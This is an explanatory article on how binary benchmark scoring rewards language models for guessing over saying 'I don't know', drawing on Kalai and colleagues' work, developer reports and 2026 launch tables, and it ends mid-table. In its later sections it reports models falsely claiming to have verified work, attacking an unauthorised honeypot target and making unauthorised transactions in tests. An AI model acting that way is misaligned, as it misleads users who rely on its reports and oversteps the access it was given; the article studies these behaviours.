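# How benchmark competition shapes developers' incentives to guess rather than abstain

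## How benchmarks score answers and why the scores matter to developers

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. A leaderboard publicly ranks models, either by benchmark score or by the votes of people who have tried them. Many benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are like school exams, with a list of questions that have known answers and a final score given as a percentage. Most popular benchmarks use binary scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure therefore scores at least as well as an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know.

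Researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology have argued since 2025 that this scoring helps explain why language models still confidently state falsehoods. Their argument extends to developers, who compete on benchmark scores. If the scores favour guessing, the competition may favour models that guess. It may also affect how much computation developers let a model use for careful reasoning or web searches before it answers.

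In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The right response would have been to abstain, or decline to answer, by saying "I don't know".

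Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is certain and correct on 60 of them, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. If it answers everything, it should get about 64 right and 36 wrong. If it abstains on the hard 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, with abstentions counted as failures, so it is about 64% with guessing and 60% with abstaining. The error rate is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, which is about 36% with guessing and zero with abstaining. A ranking based only on accuracy would therefore put the guessing model first.

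Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The guesser in the example is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of its 40 guesses 10% confidence and four are right, even though the other 36 are wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, points out that a model could hallucinate on every question and have no calibration error if it reported 0% confidence each time.

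### The value of a guess

Under binary scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday at random. Even that guess, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

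Kalai and colleagues state the general result as Observation 1. Fix a question, and let R be the finite set of plausible responses to it and A the subset of R that consists of abstentions. A grader g is binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives 0 to everything in A, and gives 1 to at least one response in R. The test-taker does not know which responses the grader will accept, so its beliefs amount to a probability distribution ρ over binary graders. Then, whatever ρ is,

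A ∩ argmax{r ∈ R} E{g ∼ ρ}[g(r)] = ∅.

An abstention never has the highest expected score. The probabilities that the grader accepts each response in the finite set R add up to at least 1, because the grader is certain to accept at least one of them. At least one of these probabilities must therefore be positive, which gives that response an expected score above zero. Abstentions always score zero, so that response has a higher expected score than any abstention.

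The proof holds regardless of how the test-taker formed its beliefs. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 preprint that a model that can search the web still has to choose between guessing and abstaining whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

However, the result gives only the direction of the incentive, and its size varies a great deal. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question gains a quarter of a point on average. A blind guess at a birthday gains less than three thousandths, so it takes 365 such guesses to gain one expected point. The incentive to guess is strong when a question has few options or the model is half sure of the answer, and close to zero when the model has no idea and many answers are possible. Observation 1 also describes an ideal test-taker that maximises its score, and whether a trained model behaves like one is an empirical question.

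### Penalties and thresholds

The obvious remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points, where L is the error penalty. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This exceeds 0, the value of abstaining, when p > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L. The confidence threshold above which answering pays is therefore

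t = L/(1 + L).

Rearranging the formula gives L = t/(1 − t), the penalty for a chosen threshold t. Different penalties affect the two versions of the model tested on 100 questions as follows.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Points if it answers all 100 | Points if it abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary scoring) | 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −260 | 60 |

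The row with L = 1 is the net score, which is correct answers minus wrong answers as a share of all questions. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by awarding t points for an abstention and none for an error. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the answer has a better than 75% chance of being right.

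A penalty works as intended only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. With L = 3, a model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will clear the threshold and answer. It will lose an average of 0.6 points per question, when it would have scored zero by abstaining.

Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. With five choices per question and a quarter-point penalty, a blind guess is worth 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 points on average. The formula gives t = 1/5 for L = 1/4, which is the same result. This penalty is only a mild deterrent, because a student who can rule out one option has a one-in-four chance of being right. A guess is then worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a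 point on average, so the student should still answer.

How large the penalty L for a wrong answer should be depends on the stakes. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but, as Kalai and colleagues observe, they attach no numbers. Any positive L fits that ranking, but binary scoring does not, because it gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer.

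They propose stating the penalty in the question. An open rubric gives the model the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, which a closed rubric leaves out. If L is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer, an open rubric with L = 1 might add to each question that a wrong answer loses a point and that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With L = 0, the instruction would be to make its best guess. Human exams with negative marking have nearly always printed the rule on the front page, so candidates can act on it. Most benchmarks for language models have closed rubrics, so a model cannot tell whether it is taking an exam that rewards guessing or answering a user who doesn't want guesses.

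Another argument for openness is fairness between developers. If a benchmark penalises errors without announcing the penalty, a cautious model wins when the penalty is high and a bold one wins when it is low, so the choice of penalty determines the ranking. If the prompt states the confidence threshold, a single model can in principle be best at every setting because it can adjust when it abstains. However, Kalai and colleagues concede that undisclosed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be. A model could learn to abstain well when a prompt states a threshold but keep guessing when it doesn't.

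### Where scores enter development

Kalai and colleagues assert that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms. If developers only checked scores after finishing a model, the way benchmarks score answers would matter much less. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, which gives the assertion some weight as an insider's account, but the paper doesn't record how OpenAI or anyone else made such a choice. For that evidence, one has to turn to the technical reports that developers publish with their models.

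*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its data and code along with its models. The team built a collection of benchmark suites to guide decisions during development, including what mixture of long and short documents to use in a late stage of training. In an early trial, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered the model's score on a subset of the benchmarks by 2.5 points, and a mixture with 34% lowered it by 0.8 points. The team chose the 34% mixture. Later they ran evaluations to choose final checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

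In that process, Ettinger and colleagues scored small trial models, which often do no better than chance on hard questions, by how much probability they assigned to the text of the correct answer rather than by accuracy. Abstaining earns no credit under this score either. Shifting probability towards "I don't know" can never raise the score, and lowers it if that probability comes from the correct answer.

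Meta's engineers describe a similar use of scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They found that finishing a training run on small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics could raise performance on "key benchmarks", and they gave such data extra weight when training the released models. They excluded the benchmarks' own training questions. In a test on a smaller model, including those questions had inflated performance on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, by 24%.

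Selection by benchmark score is most visible at the end, when a developer picks which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to release. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of PLaMo 2, a Japanese language model, saved a checkpoint after every 250 million tokens (word fragments) of a late training stage, scored each on two benchmarks and chose the one with the best balance between them. The developers of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used a 19-item test to find the best checkpoints. Scores moved up and down between neighbouring checkpoints, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that both models they shipped had the top score in their training runs.

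Selection of this kind could favour guessing without any engineer intending or noticing it. If two checkpoints have the same knowledge, but one answers the 40 hard questions in the earlier example and the other declines, the first scores higher on accuracy, 64 to 60. A team that ships the top scorer then ships the checkpoint that guesses.

To guard against overfitting to particular questions, the Allen Institute's team kept some benchmarks unused until release. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the generation before Olmo 3, urged other developers to declare which tasks they monitor during development. The team found that gains on the monitored benchmarks largely carried over to the unseen ones, which is reassuring about overfitting. But holding benchmarks back doesn't change how answers are scored. Those held back for Olmo 3 include MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, which give no more credit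 for "I don't know" than the benchmarks used during development, so a habit of guessing would carry over to them just as real knowledge does.

All of these statements come from developers who publish their methods, and the most detailed come from a non-profit. The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left and started Safe Superintelligence, gave his impression of the industry in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was discussing reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's sampled answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers must choose the training tasks, and Sutskever thought they take inspiration from the benchmarks, perhaps inadvertently, thinking "I want the evals to look great". He said he believes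 this happens, partly from hearsay, and he was explaining why models do better on tests than in practice, not why they hallucinate.

Large AI companies publish their models' benchmark scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on several of the standard accuracy benchmarks, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same ones. Kalai and colleagues cite both as signs of the attention these tests receive, along with Stanford's annual AI Index, which reprints such scores for a wider public. Presumably journalists quote the score tables released at launch, and many customers look at them first. A developer's commercial reason to care about the score depends on how much a few points of accuracy affect press coverage or sales, and the paper offers no evidence on this.

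Tests made specifically for hallucination "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community", according to the 2025 AI Index, as quoted by Kalai and colleagues. They argue that adding more of these tests would not help much, because abstaining when unsure lowers a model's score on every benchmark with binary scoring. A gain on one hallucination test therefore comes with small losses on all those benchmarks. By contrast, if a model opens too many replies with "Certainly", one test for that habit is enough, since dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on any other test.

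### Where hallucinations come from, and why they persist

Models produce falsehoods before anyone grades their answers, so scoring cannot be the origin of hallucination. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training alone leads to errors, even if the text contains no false statements and includes many abstentions.

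"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares producing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting by labelling a statement valid when it assigns it a probability above a certain cut-off. When the model sorts a test set that is half valid statements and half errors, the rate at which it produces errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts. Misspellings are rare because spelling follows patterns that make the sorting easy. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date never appeared in the training text, a model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. It then missorts half the time, which implies an error rate near 100% on such dates.

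The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how common such gaps are. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a large share of the items in a sample occur only once, the sample must have missed many more, and the share of single occurrences is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model can be expected to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The errors fall on birthdays missing from the training text, not necessarily on those that appeared once, which the model could memorise.

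The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For s = 20%, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the bound comes to about 18%. For one million it drops to about 8%, so the round figure belongs to very large samples. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also constructs a calibrated model that does no worse than roughly s, which means that the bound is close to the best possible in this setting.

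The theorem assumes an idealised setting, with random facts and a single way of writing each. Its bound depends on δ, which measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than before. δ is small when the model gives its more probable statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would escape the bound only because it predicts text badly. The theorem therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and OpenAI says explicitly that hallucinations are not inevitable in a finished product, because a model can abstain.

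Developers can teach it to do so in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Those stages reduce hallucination but have not eliminated it. Benchmark scores can also influence earlier stages, as the choice of documents for Olmo 3 shows, but the bound on errors from pretraining holds under any scoring rule. Scoring may help explain why later training leaves some of those errors in place, because according to Kalai and colleagues, developers typically use accuracy both to judge methods for reducing hallucination and to select models. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing. Errors also survive for other reasons. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counted correctly. Kalai and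 colleagues attribute that mistake mainly to a poor model for the task, one that processes text in multi-letter chunks. Other causes of error they mention are false statements in the training text and questions unlike anything in it. A better scoring rule might lead a model to abstain in such cases, but it would not improve the model's ability to count letters.

The case against current benchmarks therefore rests on three claims: scores reward guessing, developers optimise for those scores, and models guess more as a result. Observation 1 establishes that binary scoring rewards guessing, by an amount that depends on the format and on how unsure the model is. The technical reports show that some developers choose data and checkpoints by score. Neither shows that any model guesses more than it otherwise would have. A developer could optimise for accuracy and get all of its gains from added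 knowledge, without making the model readier to guess, or could train for accuracy and then correct the guessing at a later stage. Testing the third claim would require comparing models, or versions of one model, that differ in how their developers scored abstention.

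## What popular benchmarks award for "I don't know"

The more common binary scoring is among the benchmarks developers watch, the more it could shape models. Kalai and colleagues read the scoring rules of ten benchmarks. Because the field concentrates on a few of the many published benchmarks, they included every benchmark on four popular leaderboards.

Two of those leaderboards select from existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities, the flagship ranking of Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project, compared 22 models on five benchmarks in June 2025. Its maintainers had picked benchmarks that were recent, well made and not yet too easy for the best models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, averaged six benchmarks for openly available models. Updates stopped in 2025, but Kalai and colleagues kept it in the survey because it was widely cited. The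 other two each rank models on their own benchmark. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields, written after the best models were scoring close to perfect on many older tests. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard share three benchmarks, so the four leaderboards cover ten in all.

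| Benchmark | Leaderboard | What earns points | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Right option on a multiple-choice exam | None |
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Right option on a multiple-choice exam | None |
| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | Text that follows its instructions | None intended |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Quality on a 10-point rubric | Perhaps 3 or 4 out of 10 |
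| BIG-Bench Hard | Open LLM | Right option or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Open LLM | Correct answer | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Correct answer | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Correct software patch | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Correct answer | None |

Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing at least 300 words without commas. "I don't know" would meet the comma requirement but not the length requirement. Kalai and colleagues think it conceivable, but unlikely, that a grader would accept an abstention on IFEval.

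Convenience partly explains this pattern. BIG-Bench Hard includes its 23 tasks partly because each had multiple-choice or exact-match answers, which are easy to mark and leave no room for partial credit. None of HELM's selection criteria concerns abstention either. Some of the hundreds of evaluations in the full HELM collection do accept "I don't know". For example, a question in BBQ, a test for social bias on HELM's separate safety leaderboard, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell. But this rewards a model for noticing that the question lacks information, which every test-taker should notice, and not for admitting a gap in its own knowledge.

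### WildBench's rubric

WildBench uses real conversations between people and chatbots, and a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Under the rubric, a response that makes no sense gets 1 or 2, a poor one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" makes sense but doesn't solve the user's problem, so it may well score 3 or 4, two points below an otherwise fair answer that contains an invented fact.

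Binary scoring gives an error and an abstention the same score, but here an error can score higher. Suppose an abstention scores 3.5 and a flawed answer 5.5, the midpoints of their ranges, and a good answer scores 9. On a scale where an abstention earns 0 and a good answer 1, the flawed answer earns (5.5 − 3.5)/(9 − 3.5), or about 0.36. The error penalty L is then −0.36, which is a reward, so a model would score higher by answering than by abstaining even if it were certain of getting something wrong.

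This reading is based on the rubric's wording, and a grader might apply it differently. If the user wanted only a date, a wrong date is no more help than "I don't know" and could also score 3 or 4. The problem is more likely in long answers that are useful apart from one invented detail. Most users would probably prefer such an answer to none. But the rubric lists both missing key information and hallucinations as reasons for a 5 or 6. A model that leaves out a detail it doesn't know can therefore score in the same range as one that makes the detail up, and the invented detail might be right.

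### The calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy but also publishes a calibration error, based on the confidence each model states for its answers. In mid-2025 every reported accuracy was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. For example, a model that gives 90% confidence on every question and gets 15% right has a calibration error of 75 percentage points. Errors this large are good evidence of overconfidence, and the exam's creators call them loosely indicative of hallucination.

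Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error can't stand in for a hallucination rate. The model mentioned earlier is always wrong but has no calibration error because it reports 0% confidence. Another model answers all 2,500 questions correctly, also with 0% confidence, and has a calibration error of 100% although it never hallucinated.

The less extreme model shows why the second metric, calibration error, doesn't change the incentive to guess. If its developer trained it to claim 15% confidence instead of 90%, its calibration error would fall to zero, but it would still give the same wrong answers. Some users would heed the low number. Others would ignore it, and for them Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold the answer. But a model that withheld answers would lose accuracy whenever one of them was right, and accuracy determines its rank.

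Anyone with the individual results could still use the confidence figures to rescore the models, counting each answer below 75% confidence as an abstention and deducting three points for each wrong answer above that threshold. The model that reports 90% confidence and is right 15% of the time would average 0.15 − 0.85 × 3 = −2.4 points per question, far below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining.

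### Launch tables in 2026

The survey is more than a year old, and developers have moved on to other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, contains 40 rows of results. They include only two of the ten surveyed benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and a harder subset of GPQA called Diamond.

| Group | Benchmarks | What abstaining would earn |
|---|---|---|
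| Computer use | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro | Probably nothing |
| Professional work | AutomationBench, BenchCAD, BrowseComp, OpenScore String Quartets, internal design and data-science tasks, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Probably nothing on the single tests; the index combines several |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode (two versions), internal database migrations, Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Probably nothing |
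| Academic | Terminal-Bench Science, FrontierMath Tier 4, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | Nothing on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam; probably nothing on the others |
| Science and health | GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench, HealthBench Professional | A few points on HealthBench Professional; unclear on the others |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench (two versions), ExploitGym, SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro | Nothing where the score counts working exploits or solved tasks |
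| Alignment | Two computer-use safety scores, circumvention, ExploitGym honeypot, Impossible ExploitGym, internal hallucination benchmark | Probably full marks where the score counts unwanted behaviour |
| Long context | MRCR v2 at two lengths | Probably nothing |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 | Probably nothing |

"Probably" marks rows where OpenAI's post gives a score but no marking scheme. If the score is the share of tasks completed, a task the model declines counts as a failure.

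HealthBench Professional, which tests models' answers to clinicians, is the clearest exception among the capability benchmarks, though by accident. Graders check each response against a list of criteria, and long responses tend to meet more of them. To correct for this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adjusts the scores of shorter responses upward. If the same rate applies all the way down, a bare "I don't know" gains almost six points for brevity. Astra scores 64.7, so no model would win by abstaining. OpenAI also doesn't tell the models about the length penalty, which makes it a closed rubric.

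OpenAI treated policy refusals differently, leaving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the comparison on LifeSciBench, GeneBench Pro and MedChemBench because they refuse most of the questions. The models therefore have blank cells instead of scores near zero. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues for keeping such refusals separate from abstentions due to uncertainty, since a model may refuse a question it could answer.

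A small amount of guessing can change the ranking on GPQA Diamond. Astra got 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, 94.6%. Each question has four options, so a model that reliably answered about 94.7% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would be expected to match Astra's score. If it had abstained on the rest, it would have lost 1.3 points and finished behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is only an illustration, because models can usually do better than a random guess even when they are unsure, but the gaps between the leaders are about the size of the gain from guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the best score in the table is 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1, which leaves far more questions on which a guess could help.

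OpenAI also reports a model's highest score across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. If one setting made a model guess more and score higher, OpenAI would report the score from that setting.

One row in the launch table is labeled an internal hallucination benchmark. Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% (lower is better), and the columns for other companies' models are blank. But according to the accompanying text, the benchmark tests for misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as what tools it can use. The table has no row for how often Astra invents facts about the world.

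That result is in the system card. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was among the earlier models, the comparison favours Astra, because a new model that was no more accurate overall would still tend to do better on questions Sol had got wrong. Unlike accuracy, which rewards guessing, the metric counts only errors, so a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score.

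Another test in the card rewards the model for admitting a limit. OpenAI gives it a task that would normally require a web search, without access to the search tool, and counts how often its final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. OpenAI has also published hallucination rates on a separate web page, its safety evaluations hub, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

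Anthropic's recent launches also present capability benchmarks in the announcements and measures that discourage guessing in the system cards. According to Anthropic, the table for Claude Opus 4.8 covered coding, agentic skills (work that a model does over many steps with tools), reasoning and practical knowledge work. It included Humanity's Last Exam, on which the model scored 49.8% without tools. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* leads with Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, which Anthropic describes as coding and knowledge-work evaluations. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent use of net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on factual hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of the card.

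Even when a benchmark separates errors from abstentions, its results can end up being reported as an accuracy score. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, records whether each answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its creators did not intend accuracy to be the headline number, but Kalai and colleagues say it often is, and cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example.

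The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examined which benchmark results the developers of seven prominent models had reported. Almost all published scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, GPQA, AIME (a mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified. Most entries were empty for a second list of benchmarks, which includes SimpleQA and tests of bias and security, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. The institute cautions that developers also run internal tests that they rarely disclose in a comparable form, and that independent evaluators, who could fill the gap, mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics. One such evaluator, Artificial Analysis, now has a legal task with a "Hallucination-Gated All-Pass Rate", a name that suggests an invented claim can void a pass. It also runs a separate factual test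 that penalizes errors.

Ravikumar finds no reward for abstaining on four older benchmarks either: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. None of the four is in Astra's table, though he calls them dominant, so his findings are more relevant to past models than to current launches. He finds a stronger incentive to guess on the two multiple-choice tests than on HumanEval, which requires working code, and GSM8K, which requires a number. He also cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. If the error is in the answer key, a model can get the point only by giving the same wrong answer.

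### When an attempt is worth rewarding

A benchmark that rewards attempts does harm only if a wrong answer is worse for users than no answer, which isn't always the case. A programmer with a good set of tests can run them on a proposed bug fix and discard it if it fails, losing a few minutes. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday has no such test, and checking the answer takes about as long as looking up the birthday without help.

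The difference can be put into the earlier formula. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, c the cost of checking it, d the chance that the check catches a wrong answer, and D the damage from a wrong answer that gets through. Measure costs in units of the value of a right answer, and assume that the check never rejects a right one. An attempt is then worth

p − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)D

on average, against 0 for abstaining. The error penalty L has become (1 − d)D, the damage that the check fails to prevent. The attempt is worthwhile when

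p > (c + (1 − d)D)/(1 + (1 − d)D).

With D = 9 and no check, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. A perfect check that reduces the value of each attempt by 0.02 lowers the threshold to 2%, close to the zero threshold of binary scoring. If the same check misses one wrong answer in 20, the threshold rises to about 32%. Rewarding every attempt therefore makes sense when checks are nearly perfect and reduce the value of an attempt only slightly, but even a small flaw in the check makes answers that are unlikely to be right not worth giving.

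Attempts at SWE-bench tasks are useful, at least for projects with good tests. So are attempts at Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and the database migration tasks, to the extent that a user can run the result and see whether it works. The same is true of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which require working attacks on software that either succeed or don't, and of IFEval, because anyone can count words and commas. FrontierCode is less clear, because OpenAI asks for "clean, mergeable code" in its prompt, and a reviewer has to read code to judge whether it is clean.

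On SRE-Bench, where models work out the logic of compiled software, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. But a user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which one succeeded.

In coding, a model's account of its own work can make failures harder to find. The system card includes a test of how often models misreport what they did, for example by claiming to have verified something when they hadn't, on tasks selected to provoke dishonesty. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra, according to OpenAI. A programmer who believes a false report may skip the check that would have caught the error. SWE-bench gives a wrong patch zero whether it comes with an honest warning or a false assurance, so even where users can check the work, accuracy doesn't measure the honest reporting they need.

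Some attempts can also do harm beyond giving a wrong result. OpenAI's honeypot test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left an easier but unauthorised target in the surrounding test system. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. A model that gave up would have done no harm. Outside a test, a failed attempt at a computer-use task like those in OSWorld 2.0 might also make a mistaken purchase or delete a file. In deliberately adversarial workplace simulations without a confirmation policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%.

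Mathematical answers are only sometimes as easy to check as code. A user can substitute a solution back into an equation, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But Omni-MATH and MATH are graded against reference answers, which a person with a new problem doesn't have. A second model isn't always a reliable check either, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematical problems. Rewarding attempts on these benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, makes sense for users who can verify the result independently. Puzzles such as those in BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR and ARC-AGI are also only partly easy to check, because the user has all the information needed but may have to redo much of the reasoning.

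Wrong answers are harder to check on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, most of the science and health group, and BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The title of the GPQA paper calls its questions "Google-proof", which means that a quick search won't expose a wrong answer. BrowseComp answers are easier to check if the model links to the page where it found them. WildBench and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index include both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check.

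By this division, the objection to binary scoring applies to a smaller share of Astra's launch table than of the 2025 survey, because so many of the table's rows are now coding, computer use and cybersecurity tests. It still applies fully to GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and the table has no factual test that penalizes errors to offset them. An open rubric could handle both kinds of task by setting L = 0 for a coding problem with good tests and a high L for a question about a drug dose. Without an open rubric, a model must infer from the question alone whether a failed attempt is harmless, and how well it does so depends on what its training rewarded.

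## OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and how training rewards affect guessing

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark can show how often a model guesses, because it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the benchmark in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A ChatGPT model grades each response against the reference answer. Hedging earns no credit, so a response that names the right goalscorer but adds that another player may have scored too counts as incorrect.

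SimpleQA's questions are hard by design. The question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. This selection makes SimpleQA good at exposing guesses, but a model's error rate on it is probably much higher than in everyday use. A second person also had to reach the same answer to each question independently. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

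SimpleQA's creators meant to report two percentages together: accuracy, and the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. For a single number they suggest the harmonic mean of the two, called the F-score. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this works out as

F = 2c/(1 + a).

A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that answers 80% of the questions it attempts correctly reaches the same F-score with about 19% of all questions right.

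The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. One more attempt raises the score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance. A penalty of 0.25 points per wrong answer would set the same threshold. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a version of this loophole, which Adam Kalai pointed out to them, and say a fixed penalty for wrong answers would close it. With a penalty of 9 points, none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero.

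Their own results show that the ranking of models depends on the metric. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o led by 9.3 points on accuracy but by only 3.4 on the F-score. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would have put Claude ahead, with −7.2 against −22.6.

Google's researchers kept the F-score when they published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, and reported a score of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Kalai and colleagues use the launch post for Gemini 3, published later that year, as their example of accuracy being the headline figure.

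### The two models compared

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and on the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then repeated the test with an open rubric that gave credit only for correct answers and included an instruction to guess.

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
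| No scoring rule | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
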